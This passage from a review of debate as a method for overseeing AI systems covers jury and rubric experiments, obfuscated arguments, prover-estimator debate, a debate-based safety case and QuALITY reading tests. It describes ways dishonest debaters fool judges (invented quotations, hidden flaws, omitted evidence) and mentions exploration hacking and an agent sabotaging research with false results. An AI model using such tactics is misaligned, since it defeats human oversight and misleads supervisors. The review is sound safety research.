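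Whether the debate itself contributed is less clear. In the experiment that varied the jury, a single juror with no assigned character agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same as the single judge in the main comparison, who saw no debate. If that juror had read the debate, the debate added nothing. If not, none of the conditions isolates the debate's effect.

Harrasse and colleagues say that the assigned characters raised agreement by 5.7 points on subjective tasks, such as writing and ethics, but by only 0.5 points on objective ones, such as coding and mathematics. This would fit the idea that a varied jury is better at predicting people's preferences than at finding right answers. But the breakdown is hard to reconcile with the main result, because the jury scored about 81% on both kinds of task and 85.1% overall.

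Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that a group of judges can be worse than one. They used six models to mark 600 Korean essays and 700 article summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. In the main group method, one judge was told to be strict and another to be lenient. The two saw each other's marks and reasons and revised their own over four rounds, and the result was the average of their final marks. The table shows the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the human mark, with large misses counting more heavily.

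| Method | Error on essays | Error on summaries | Average essay mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 3.35 |
| Two neutral judges who confer | 0.733 | 0.687 | 3.25 |
| A strict and a lenient judge who confer | 0.935 | 0.813 | 2.90 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 | 2.73 |

People gave the essays an average score of 3.49. When a strict judge and a lenient judge discussed the essays, the strict judge dominated and pulled the marks down. The error generally grew with further discussion after the first exchange, and it was larger still when the judges saw only each other's reasons and not the scores. Even with a different model in each role, no pair beat the best single judge.

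The judges in this study debated each other about an essay, whereas the jurors in the study by Harrasse and colleagues read a debate between advocates and then voted separately. The jurors also chose between two answers instead of giving marks, so being equally harsh on both would not change their choice, while a harsh judge gives lower marks. The strict and lenient pair also ranked the essays less accurately than the single judge did, which harshness alone does not explain. Together, the two studies give some reason to collect separate votes from judges and little reason to have judges negotiate a shared mark.

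### Whether correct answers get better marks

A rubric score is useful for oversight only if correct arguments tend to score higher than incorrect ones. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* tests this on questions with known answers. Three copies of Phi-4 discussed each question, and GPT-5-mini scored their arguments with the paper's eight-part rubric. An answer won if it had the highest average score in both of the first two rounds. If the debaters all agreed after the first round, the program accepted their answer without scoring it. If different answers scored highest in the two rounds, the program used a majority vote.

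| Questions | One Phi-4 alone | Majority vote of three | GPT-5-mini's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 55.0% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Harder questions, ten options | 39.0% | 36.4% | 39.2% |
| Several steps of reasoning, yes or no | 59.2% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Legal contracts, yes or no | 64.8% | 64.4% | 64.8% |

The marks beat a majority vote by almost seven points on general knowledge, but added almost nothing to a vote on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5-mini is a much stronger model than Phi-4, however, so on general knowledge it may have given higher marks to answers that matched its own. That would not help a supervisor who knows less than the debaters.

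GPT-5-mini answered 83.4% of the contract questions correctly on its own, but the final answer was correct only 64.8% of the time when it judged Phi-4's arguments. Part of the gap must come from questions where all three debaters agreed on a wrong answer, because those questions never reached the judge. The judge also could not check whether a quoted clause was real, because its published prompt contains the debaters' arguments but not the contract.

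The rubric gives a lot of credit for detail. A debater gets full marks for evidence quality by offering precise examples and figures, and for specificity by being precise in general. Factual grounding also rewards several specific facts, if they are accurate. A judge that cannot recognise an invented figure could therefore reward it on three of the eight dimensions.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct study of whether well-argued transcripts lead to correct answers. One model, the Constructor, makes a case, and another, the Auditor, looks for errors in it. A third model reads both and gives the final answer. A judge scores the Constructor and Auditor from 1 to 3 on how well they follow instructions, justify claims and cite evidence. The score is gated, meaning the total becomes 0 if the judge finds a critical failure such as invented evidence.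 They plan to count cases where the reasoning scores highly but the final answer is wrong, in mathematics, factual questions and essay scoring.

The results so far cover only essay scoring, and they compare the judge's marks with the debaters' confidence rather than with correct answers. Confidence means the probability that a model gave to each word-sized piece of text as it wrote. The average correlation with the judge's marks was 0.34 for the Constructor and 0.18 for the Auditor. Even these modest figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest correlation for each.

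Confidence was better at predicting critical failures. Given a response the judge had flagged and one it had not, the confidence measure identified the flagged one about 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor. But the same judge supplied the flags, so if it believed an invented quotation, that quotation would count as sound evidence.

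## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A judge who is fooled by an invented quotation can still reach the right verdict if the other debater points out that it's fake. That doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, because the other debater can't say where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people arguing for wrong answers could often build such arguments on purpose, and it offered no fix.

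### The human experiments

In each debate, two people argued over a physics puzzle, on topics such as icebergs, circular train tracks and a ball on a string. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive, so the team began accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to ensure that the puzzles would be too hard for them.

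Dishonest debaters began with simpler tactics, and the team wrote a rule against each. When debaters avoided straight answers, the team made both sides state separate claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. When debaters made true claims that left a false impression, the team let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer at all. When debaters used a vague word and decided later what it meant, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

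Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story. A debater who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't need to change theirs, because they don't know which step is false either. Whichever step they are asked about, they can answer that it is very probably true.

A debater builds an obfuscated argument by choosing a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. In formal logic, someone defending a false claim F can pick any statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can keep splitting each claim in a similar way, which gives four claims, then eight, and 128 after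 seven rounds, with only one false claim at each stage.

Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long. In two that Barnes and Christiano published, writing out less than half of the argument took about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single small claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The evidence is informal. According to *Writeup*, an earlier report on the project, the team tested its rules mostly internally, without outside pools of judges and debaters. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they did not systematically check whether other experts could find the flaws.

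### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with 100 plausible steps. The answer depends on all of them, and one is false. Bob knows on independent grounds that the answer is wrong, but every step looks equally good to him. If he can challenge only one step, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false one, so in training Alice would win, on average, 99 of these debates for every one she lost. Ten challenges would raise Bob's chance to 10%.

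A long argument whose flaw nobody can locate breaks the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because that premise assumes an opponent as able as the liar can find the false step. The rest of the original case for debate can still hold, since one of the steps is false and the judge might recognise the error at once if somebody pointed to it.

The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Alice can respond that Bob's proof that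 the test works must also contain an error, though she doesn't know where. If the judge spot-checks both arguments, every step of Bob's and almost every step of Alice's will turn out to be right.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because searching for factors is obviously harder than checking a short proof. The dishonest physics arguments contained no similar clue.

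They conclude that a long argument can be trusted only if random checks would probably expose a wrong conclusion. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if its conclusion could be wrong only when many steps are wrong. If 30 of Alice's 100 steps had to be false for her conclusion to fail, five random checks would find a false one about 84% of the time.

If the debaters have ordinary computing power, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to cover only MA, which is a much weaker result than the PSPACE theorem. MA is the class of problems whose answers have proofs short enough for a randomised algorithm to check in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano also think that experts are justifiably confident about many things that they could not prove this way. For example, a physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that one approach works, but have no step-by-step argument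 that would convince a layperson.

### What a judge sees

A judge scoring the debate as a whole sees 100 specific steps from Alice, each with a reason, and a general objection from Bob. Alice will tend to get higher marks for detail, evidence and answering questions. This prediction is based on how judges score other debates, and the 2020 experiments did not measure it. In free-form debates, Barnes and Christiano found it less clear that obfuscation helped, because dishonest debaters already had easier tactics, such as drawing attention away from a weak point.

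A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound argument. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". If a judge accepts such claims when the critic hasn't identified a specific error, the critic can defeat sound arguments as easily as unsound ones.

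Marking each step separately does not solve the problem, even if every step must pass, because the false step looks like the others. Over 100 steps, even rare mistakes by the checker would add up, so requiring every step to pass would reject many sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that if checking every step is practical, the debaters could simply write out their full proofs for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

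### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) keep the written-out proof but reduce how much people have to check. In their protocol, Alice writes down every step of an agreed procedure. Bob reads the whole record and either accepts it or names one step for the judge to check. If he names a step, Alice wins if it is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

Each step must be small enough for Bob to check himself. For a 100-step argument, he makes 100 checks and the judge makes one. If he makes no mistakes, his chance of finding the false step rises from 1% to 100%. Alice can no longer just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X. She would have to write out a search through all the candidates, which she could never finish.

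The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

Some steps depend on human judgement, which varies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

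Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore assumes that if every human judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgements needed to settle a challenge grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters would be enough.

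The main drawback is having to write everything out. A coding model would have to explain every piece of its program in advance, including the parts nobody disputes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the written-out version can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own reasoning is short.

How much an opponent helps also depends on the kind of argument. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that if a small share of wrong human judgements would not change the answer, a single system can prove its result to a weak checker that looks up only a few of the judgements. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some results depend on every judgement being right. In a contract, for example, a single misplaced comma may cost millions. A few random checks would almost certainly miss the comma, but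 a second debater who reads the whole contract can point to it.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is meant to avoid writing everything out. Bob only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

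1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or says that it is about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would follow.
5. Bob pays Alice if the result supports her bet, and she pays him if it doesn't.
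6. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. If Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice bet that this was too low, she gains 0.7 if the claim comes out true and loses 0.3 if it comes out false. When Bob's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next, she breaks even on average. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice can lose early bets to a lying Bob and still finish ahead when human judgement settles the last bet.

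Alice also gets a small reward if her original answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. If she can't beat Bob on the later bets, this reward is her only way to make money, and answering correctly gives her the best chance of getting it.

In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since 99 of the 100 steps are true, her average gain is zero. Bob has neutralised the argument without knowing where the error is. (The example puts all the steps in one round for simplicity. The computation that the theorem allows Bob grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a real debate would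 divide the steps over several rounds.)

### The stability assumption

Suppose Alice is right and all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still claim that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. His probability for the whole argument is completely wrong, but he is off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains just 0.01 when a human checks one. Her sound argument looks almost the same as the obfuscated one.

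The theorem's guarantee therefore covers an honest Alice only if she can find a stable way to split her claim. A split is stable if, when Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times ε. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to Bob's errors, so a smaller ρ is better.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. With 60 studies, 40 would be favourable, and the drug would lose its majority only if at least ten of those were overturned. To deny the majority without singling out particular studies, Bob has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can then win a substantial bet by picking a sound one.

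| | 100 steps, all needed | 60 studies, 40 favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to overturn the conclusion | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest error in Bob's probabilities that lets him deny it | 1 point per step | 25 points per favourable study |
| ρ | 100 | 4 |

The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her way of splitting the claim is stable, she can guarantee herself a certain average payoff, however powerful Bob is. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, and even without stability, some Bob with not much more computing power can hold her to roughly that payoff multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So if Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his best response, she does best by answering correctly.

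If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she will lose. The protocol is less useful as a result, but it still doesn't reward false answers. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because they depend on every line, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer and debating the rest. But Alice needs only one stable argument. For example, a programmer might replace a long chain of reasoning about why some code works with a large set of tests, so doubt about any one test hardly matters.

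The payoffs can also become very small. Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels at which claims are split. With three levels, it is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 for ρ = 100. A training algorithm would struggle to detect the second amount.

The definition of stability has changed since the protocol first appeared. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed an error in the original version of the main theorem. The July 2026 version limits how far the overall probability of each subclaim can be off, whereas the earlier one used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

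Even the corrected theorem holds only on average, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers. This shows that a suitable Bob exists, but people need debate when they don't have those answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

### From a theorem to an honest system

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else must be true for a developer to rely on a system trained this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers.

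| What must hold | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters have learned to play about as well as they can | Further training brings little improvement, and the models are not avoiding strategies that would win | Nobody has a reliable test for avoided strategies |
| Debaters who play that well are nearly always correct | A proof about the protocol, and trials of human judges on questions with known answers | Stability has no supporting evidence yet, and judges may share unknown biases |
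| The agent stays correct in use | Debate training continues during deployment | Updates must be frequent enough to prevent drift |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | The agent works in an isolated datacentre that is reset after each run | The argument fails where even a few errors could be disastrous |

Exploration hacking occurs when a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Training could not then reward the counterargument, and the debate would look settled although one side had held back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training one debater further against a fixed opponent to see whether it suddenly wins more. They expect a reliable method to need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

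Human judges must also decide debates correctly often enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but mistakes that most judges share would not. Because people could not judge every debate, a model would have to imitate them, and that model might make its own errors or have its own aims.

Prover-estimator debate also lacks the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano used against vague language. Alice could change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and a judge who sees only the last small claim would not notice. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two methods.

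They say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally for mostly justifying the deployment of a system that is already built, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it specifies how to train and retrain the agent.

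### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The prover argued for a given answer to a reading-comprehension question about a passage that was often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims, and the estimator learned to make its probabilities match those judgements. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover so that it could respond to the prover's current strategy.

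Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the incentives in the theorem don't carry over to ordinary training and that the problem is more than a lack of scale. Training barely changed the main prover's behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a prover does once it has learned to play. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer its own subclaims, and these models could hardly write coherent ones. But the failure does show that the "suitable Bob" in the proof may be hard to produce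 in practice. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps took four days, which suggests that larger tests will need a lot of computing time.

Guan and Hou's experiment didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and the researchers didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover created any. The 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues don't fill this gap, since their critic didn't assign probabilities to subclaims. Guan and Hou recommend training an estimator to give reliable probabilities before testing it on deep arguments with hidden errors.

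## Judges who cannot see the evidence

If a debate is about a contract that the judge hasn't read, one false sentence about a clause may be enough to mislead the judge, who has nothing to compare it with. The best-known experiments on debate create this situation on purpose by letting only the debaters read a text. Access to the text is the debaters' only advantage. It is a convenient stand-in for expertise because the researchers know the right answer and control what the judge sees.

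Debate experiments usually use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that consists mostly of science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers choose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that careful readers got right. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Since the stories are invented, judges can't rely on what they already know.

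Debaters may quote the story. In the later experiments, a program marks a quotation as verified if the quoted words appear in the story. This pass/fail check applies to each quotation separately and lets judges confirm that a quotation is real even though they cannot see the story. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

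Verification checks only the wording of a quotation. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the question is what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The honest side's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a quotation can't show that something is missing from the text.

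### The QuALITY experiments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, which were negative. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for assigned answers and picked up to three excerpts in support. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to read this material and search the story itself. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after finding them misleading.

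The earlier experiment might have shown no significant gain because neither writer had seen the other's argument and so could not rebut it. The two-turn experiment therefore added counter-arguments. Its 16 judges, selected for their performance in a pilot, had five minutes for each decision. Again, there was no significant gain.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story themselves. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters after each round and decided when to stop. Judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

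Judges in this experiment also earned a score of log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. So the consultancy judges would have scored better on average by ignoring the consultant and saying 50%, even though they chose the right answer 74% of the time. This can happen because confident mistakes lower the score so much. Giving 95% to the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

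Khan and colleagues got good results from model debaters a few months later. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Allowing human judges to ask questions during the debate made no difference.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then trained the debaters. A small Llama 3 model debated copies of itself and was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side, so training didn't require the right answers. Training the debaters this way raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training a consultant the same way produced no improvement.

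| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one argument each (2022) | People with 90 seconds to search the story | 73% with excerpts only | 72% |
| People, with counter-arguments (2022) | People with five minutes to search the story | 75% with excerpts only | 72% |
| People (2023) | People | 74% in consultancy | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 80% in consultancy | 78% |
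| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% alone, 78% in consultancy | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Models | 48% alone, 54% in consultancy | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B at several stages of training (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | 68% in consultancy | 77% |

The first row covers only about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. In the second row, judges could also decline to answer, and did so about 7% of the time.

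### Evidence or argument

The 2022 experiments measured what arguments add to evidence, since the judges could search the story and the comparison group already had the excerpts. When Khan and colleagues compared debate with a judge answering alone, that judge had no story, excerpts or arguments. The gain from 48% to 76% therefore includes the effect of everything a debate supplies, excerpts as well as arguments.

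The later debates were also longer, and the debaters and judges were often more skilled. But length is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

Another experiment tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only arguments. This fits the 2022 results well. Much of debate's value in this setting comes from retrieving evidence, and the arguments around the quotations mostly help the side that is wrong.

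When the judge cannot see the evidence, the debaters retrieve it, and each has a reason to find the passage that the other left out. A neutral search tool might do as well, and comparing it with debate would show how much the rivalry contributes. Retrieval can be valuable in itself. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge saw on average only 3.5% of the story. A supervisor with a million pages of records would need similar help finding the relevant passages.

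But a judge who can read the source should read it. Khan and colleagues' model judge reached 92.5% with the full story, so debate closed only about 60% of the gap between judging without the story or a debate and judging with the story. On Kenton and colleagues' three hidden-text tasks, every judge model also did best when given the article, even Gemma 7B, a small Google model that gained nothing from debate.

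The results also depend on having a source to quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. They suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulations or experimental data instead. However, some of a capable model's knowledge comes from its training as a whole, and there may be no document it could cite for a judge.

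### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should let the consultant choose its answer instead of assigning it a wrong one half of the time. Letting it choose is usually a better way to use an untrusted model, which makes it a harder baseline for debate to beat.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a consultant's arguments for right answers and 50% of its arguments for wrong ones. If the consultant is assigned right and wrong answers equally often, the judge is correct in 70% of the first cases and 50% of the second, or 60% overall. Now suppose the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, and training rewards it for being believed. It does best by always choosing the right answer, because the judge accepts those arguments more often. The supervisor can then skip the judge and adopt the consultant's choice, which would be right every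 time.

Open consultancy works only if right answers are easier to defend, because the trained consultant will choose the wrong answer whenever it is more convincing. Roger nevertheless gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

Kenton and colleagues tried open consultancy without training the models. They selected the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself, and compared these with open debates. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But the consultant's choice was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always accepted it would have scored 88%.

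The judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them somewhat less accurate when the stronger model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had not. This is an advantage in training because a judge who approves whatever answer the model chose will reinforce its mistakes. Open consultancy is the fairer test of overall accuracy, but that measure can hide this difference.

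Assigning the answers also has a reasonable defence. Michael and colleagues wanted to start both formats from even odds and to represent the worst case of training on human approval. One reply to Roger's post adds that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the format. A lone consultant might convince a non-expert that √3 is rational, or that it is irrational, but a judge who sees both arguments can compare them.

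Arnesen and colleagues measured the value of that comparison by adding two further baselines:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants together, neither of whom has seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, but seven of those points came from hearing both sides and comparing them. At most two came from the debaters answering each other, and differences in training between the debaters and the consultants may explain those two instead. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two.

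This is a problem for the 2018 argument, which relies on an honest debater exposing the other side's lies. Judges in this experiment were more accurate with debate, but there is little sign that refutation was the reason. The debaters were small models, though, and stronger ones may be better at answering an opponent.

### The mistakes that remained

Two of the research groups read the transcripts that their human judges had judged incorrectly and recorded the causes of the errors. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts with each cause, and a verdict could have several causes. The columns for human debaters cover only about 25 wrong verdicts each.

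| Cause | Consultancy, people | Debate, people | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |

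Omitted context was the main problem in consultancy. A dishonest consultant can quote several real passages that suit its answer and leave out the one that refutes it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none. They then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passage, but the most common mistake was that the honest debater failed to do so. Both groups find this encouraging because better debaters should choose better quotations, though Michael and colleagues acknowledge that better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. Better searching would not fix every error either, because in 26% of the wrong verdicts on GPT-4-Turbo's debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

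In a third of the wrong verdicts on debates between people, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing which side they favored, so the other debater had no chance to respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

### Giving the judge a few questions

When debaters quote a text, they choose which evidence the judge sees. The judge could instead decide what to check, but a small experiment from April 2026 found that this can backfire. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, each described in about a page. The judge hadn't read the descriptions but could ask a limited number of questions about claims in the debate. Another copy of the model, which had the description, said whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

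The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

With two questions, the larger judge made about five times as many mistakes as with none. About 60% of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong followed a bad answer from the checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but mentioned no dispute, so the checker should have answered that the text did not address the point. It answered "no" instead, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

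About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, the checker confirmed it, and the judge then trusted that debater on the question itself. A confirmed claim can therefore mislead a judge who doesn't check whether the conclusion depends on it.

The specific numbers probably don't generalise. The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no evidence, so the debates were unusually easy, and it may have been able to guess many answers from their wording. The 39 debates with 20 questions also don't show that enough checking solves the problem. A dishonest debater with a 5% chance of winning each debate would still lose all 39 about one time in seven.

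The result also doesn't conflict with the benefit of verified quotations. String matching is almost never wrong, but it confirms only that certain words appear in a text. Using a model to decide whether the text supports a claim can resolve more of the dispute. However, the model can be wrong, and the judge may give its answer more weight than everything else in the debate.

The mechanism seems likely to occur elsewhere. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports on model judges that could inspect a piece of work and its surroundings themselves, without a debate. A single plainly worded hint about the verdict still overturned many correct judgements, for every judge model and on all five task collections. The judges often continued to investigate, but looked for ways to justify the hint instead of testing it. Among the commercial models, correct verdicts changed more often when the judge investigated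 more.

### Debaters who defend what they believe

In the QuALITY experiments, one debater usually has to defend an answer it may not believe. *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) instead holds debates only where two expert models disagree, and each defends its own answer. A weaker "blind" judge then decides from their arguments. This consistently beat relying on one expert across six tasks involving several languages and images.

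*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) had used much the same design for questions about images. The experts were four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The judge, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, read each expert's description of the image and a two-round debate. The table gives accuracy on the questions where an expert disagreed with one of the others.

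| | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo-D | Molmo-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 55.0% | 45.2% | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| Judge after consultancy | 59.9% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Judge after debate | 60.5% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

The consultants here also argued for answers they believed, which makes this a fairer comparison than the usual one. Debate still beat consultancy, but its lead depended heavily on the expert. The lead was almost 13 points for Molmo-O but only 0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest expert. With debate, a supervisor who already knew which model was best would gain 5.5 points over using that model alone, but consultancy would provide nearly all of that gain. When one expert was much stronger than the other, debate sometimes made results worse.

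The judge was also weaker than the experts only in that it couldn't see the pictures. It was several times their size and had learned to reason from a much stronger model, so it may have solved some of the mathematical questions itself once it had the descriptions. Unlike the judges in the later QuALITY experiments, it had no verified evidence. If one expert described something that wasn't in the picture, only the other expert could object, and the judge would still have to decide which one was right.

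## Judges who see everything but lack the skill to check it

A judge can see the whole problem and the whole answer and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. For example, someone who can't program learns little from reading code. Retrieving evidence doesn't help such a judge. The critic has to explain a mistake the judge could not find in a way that lets the judge recognize it.

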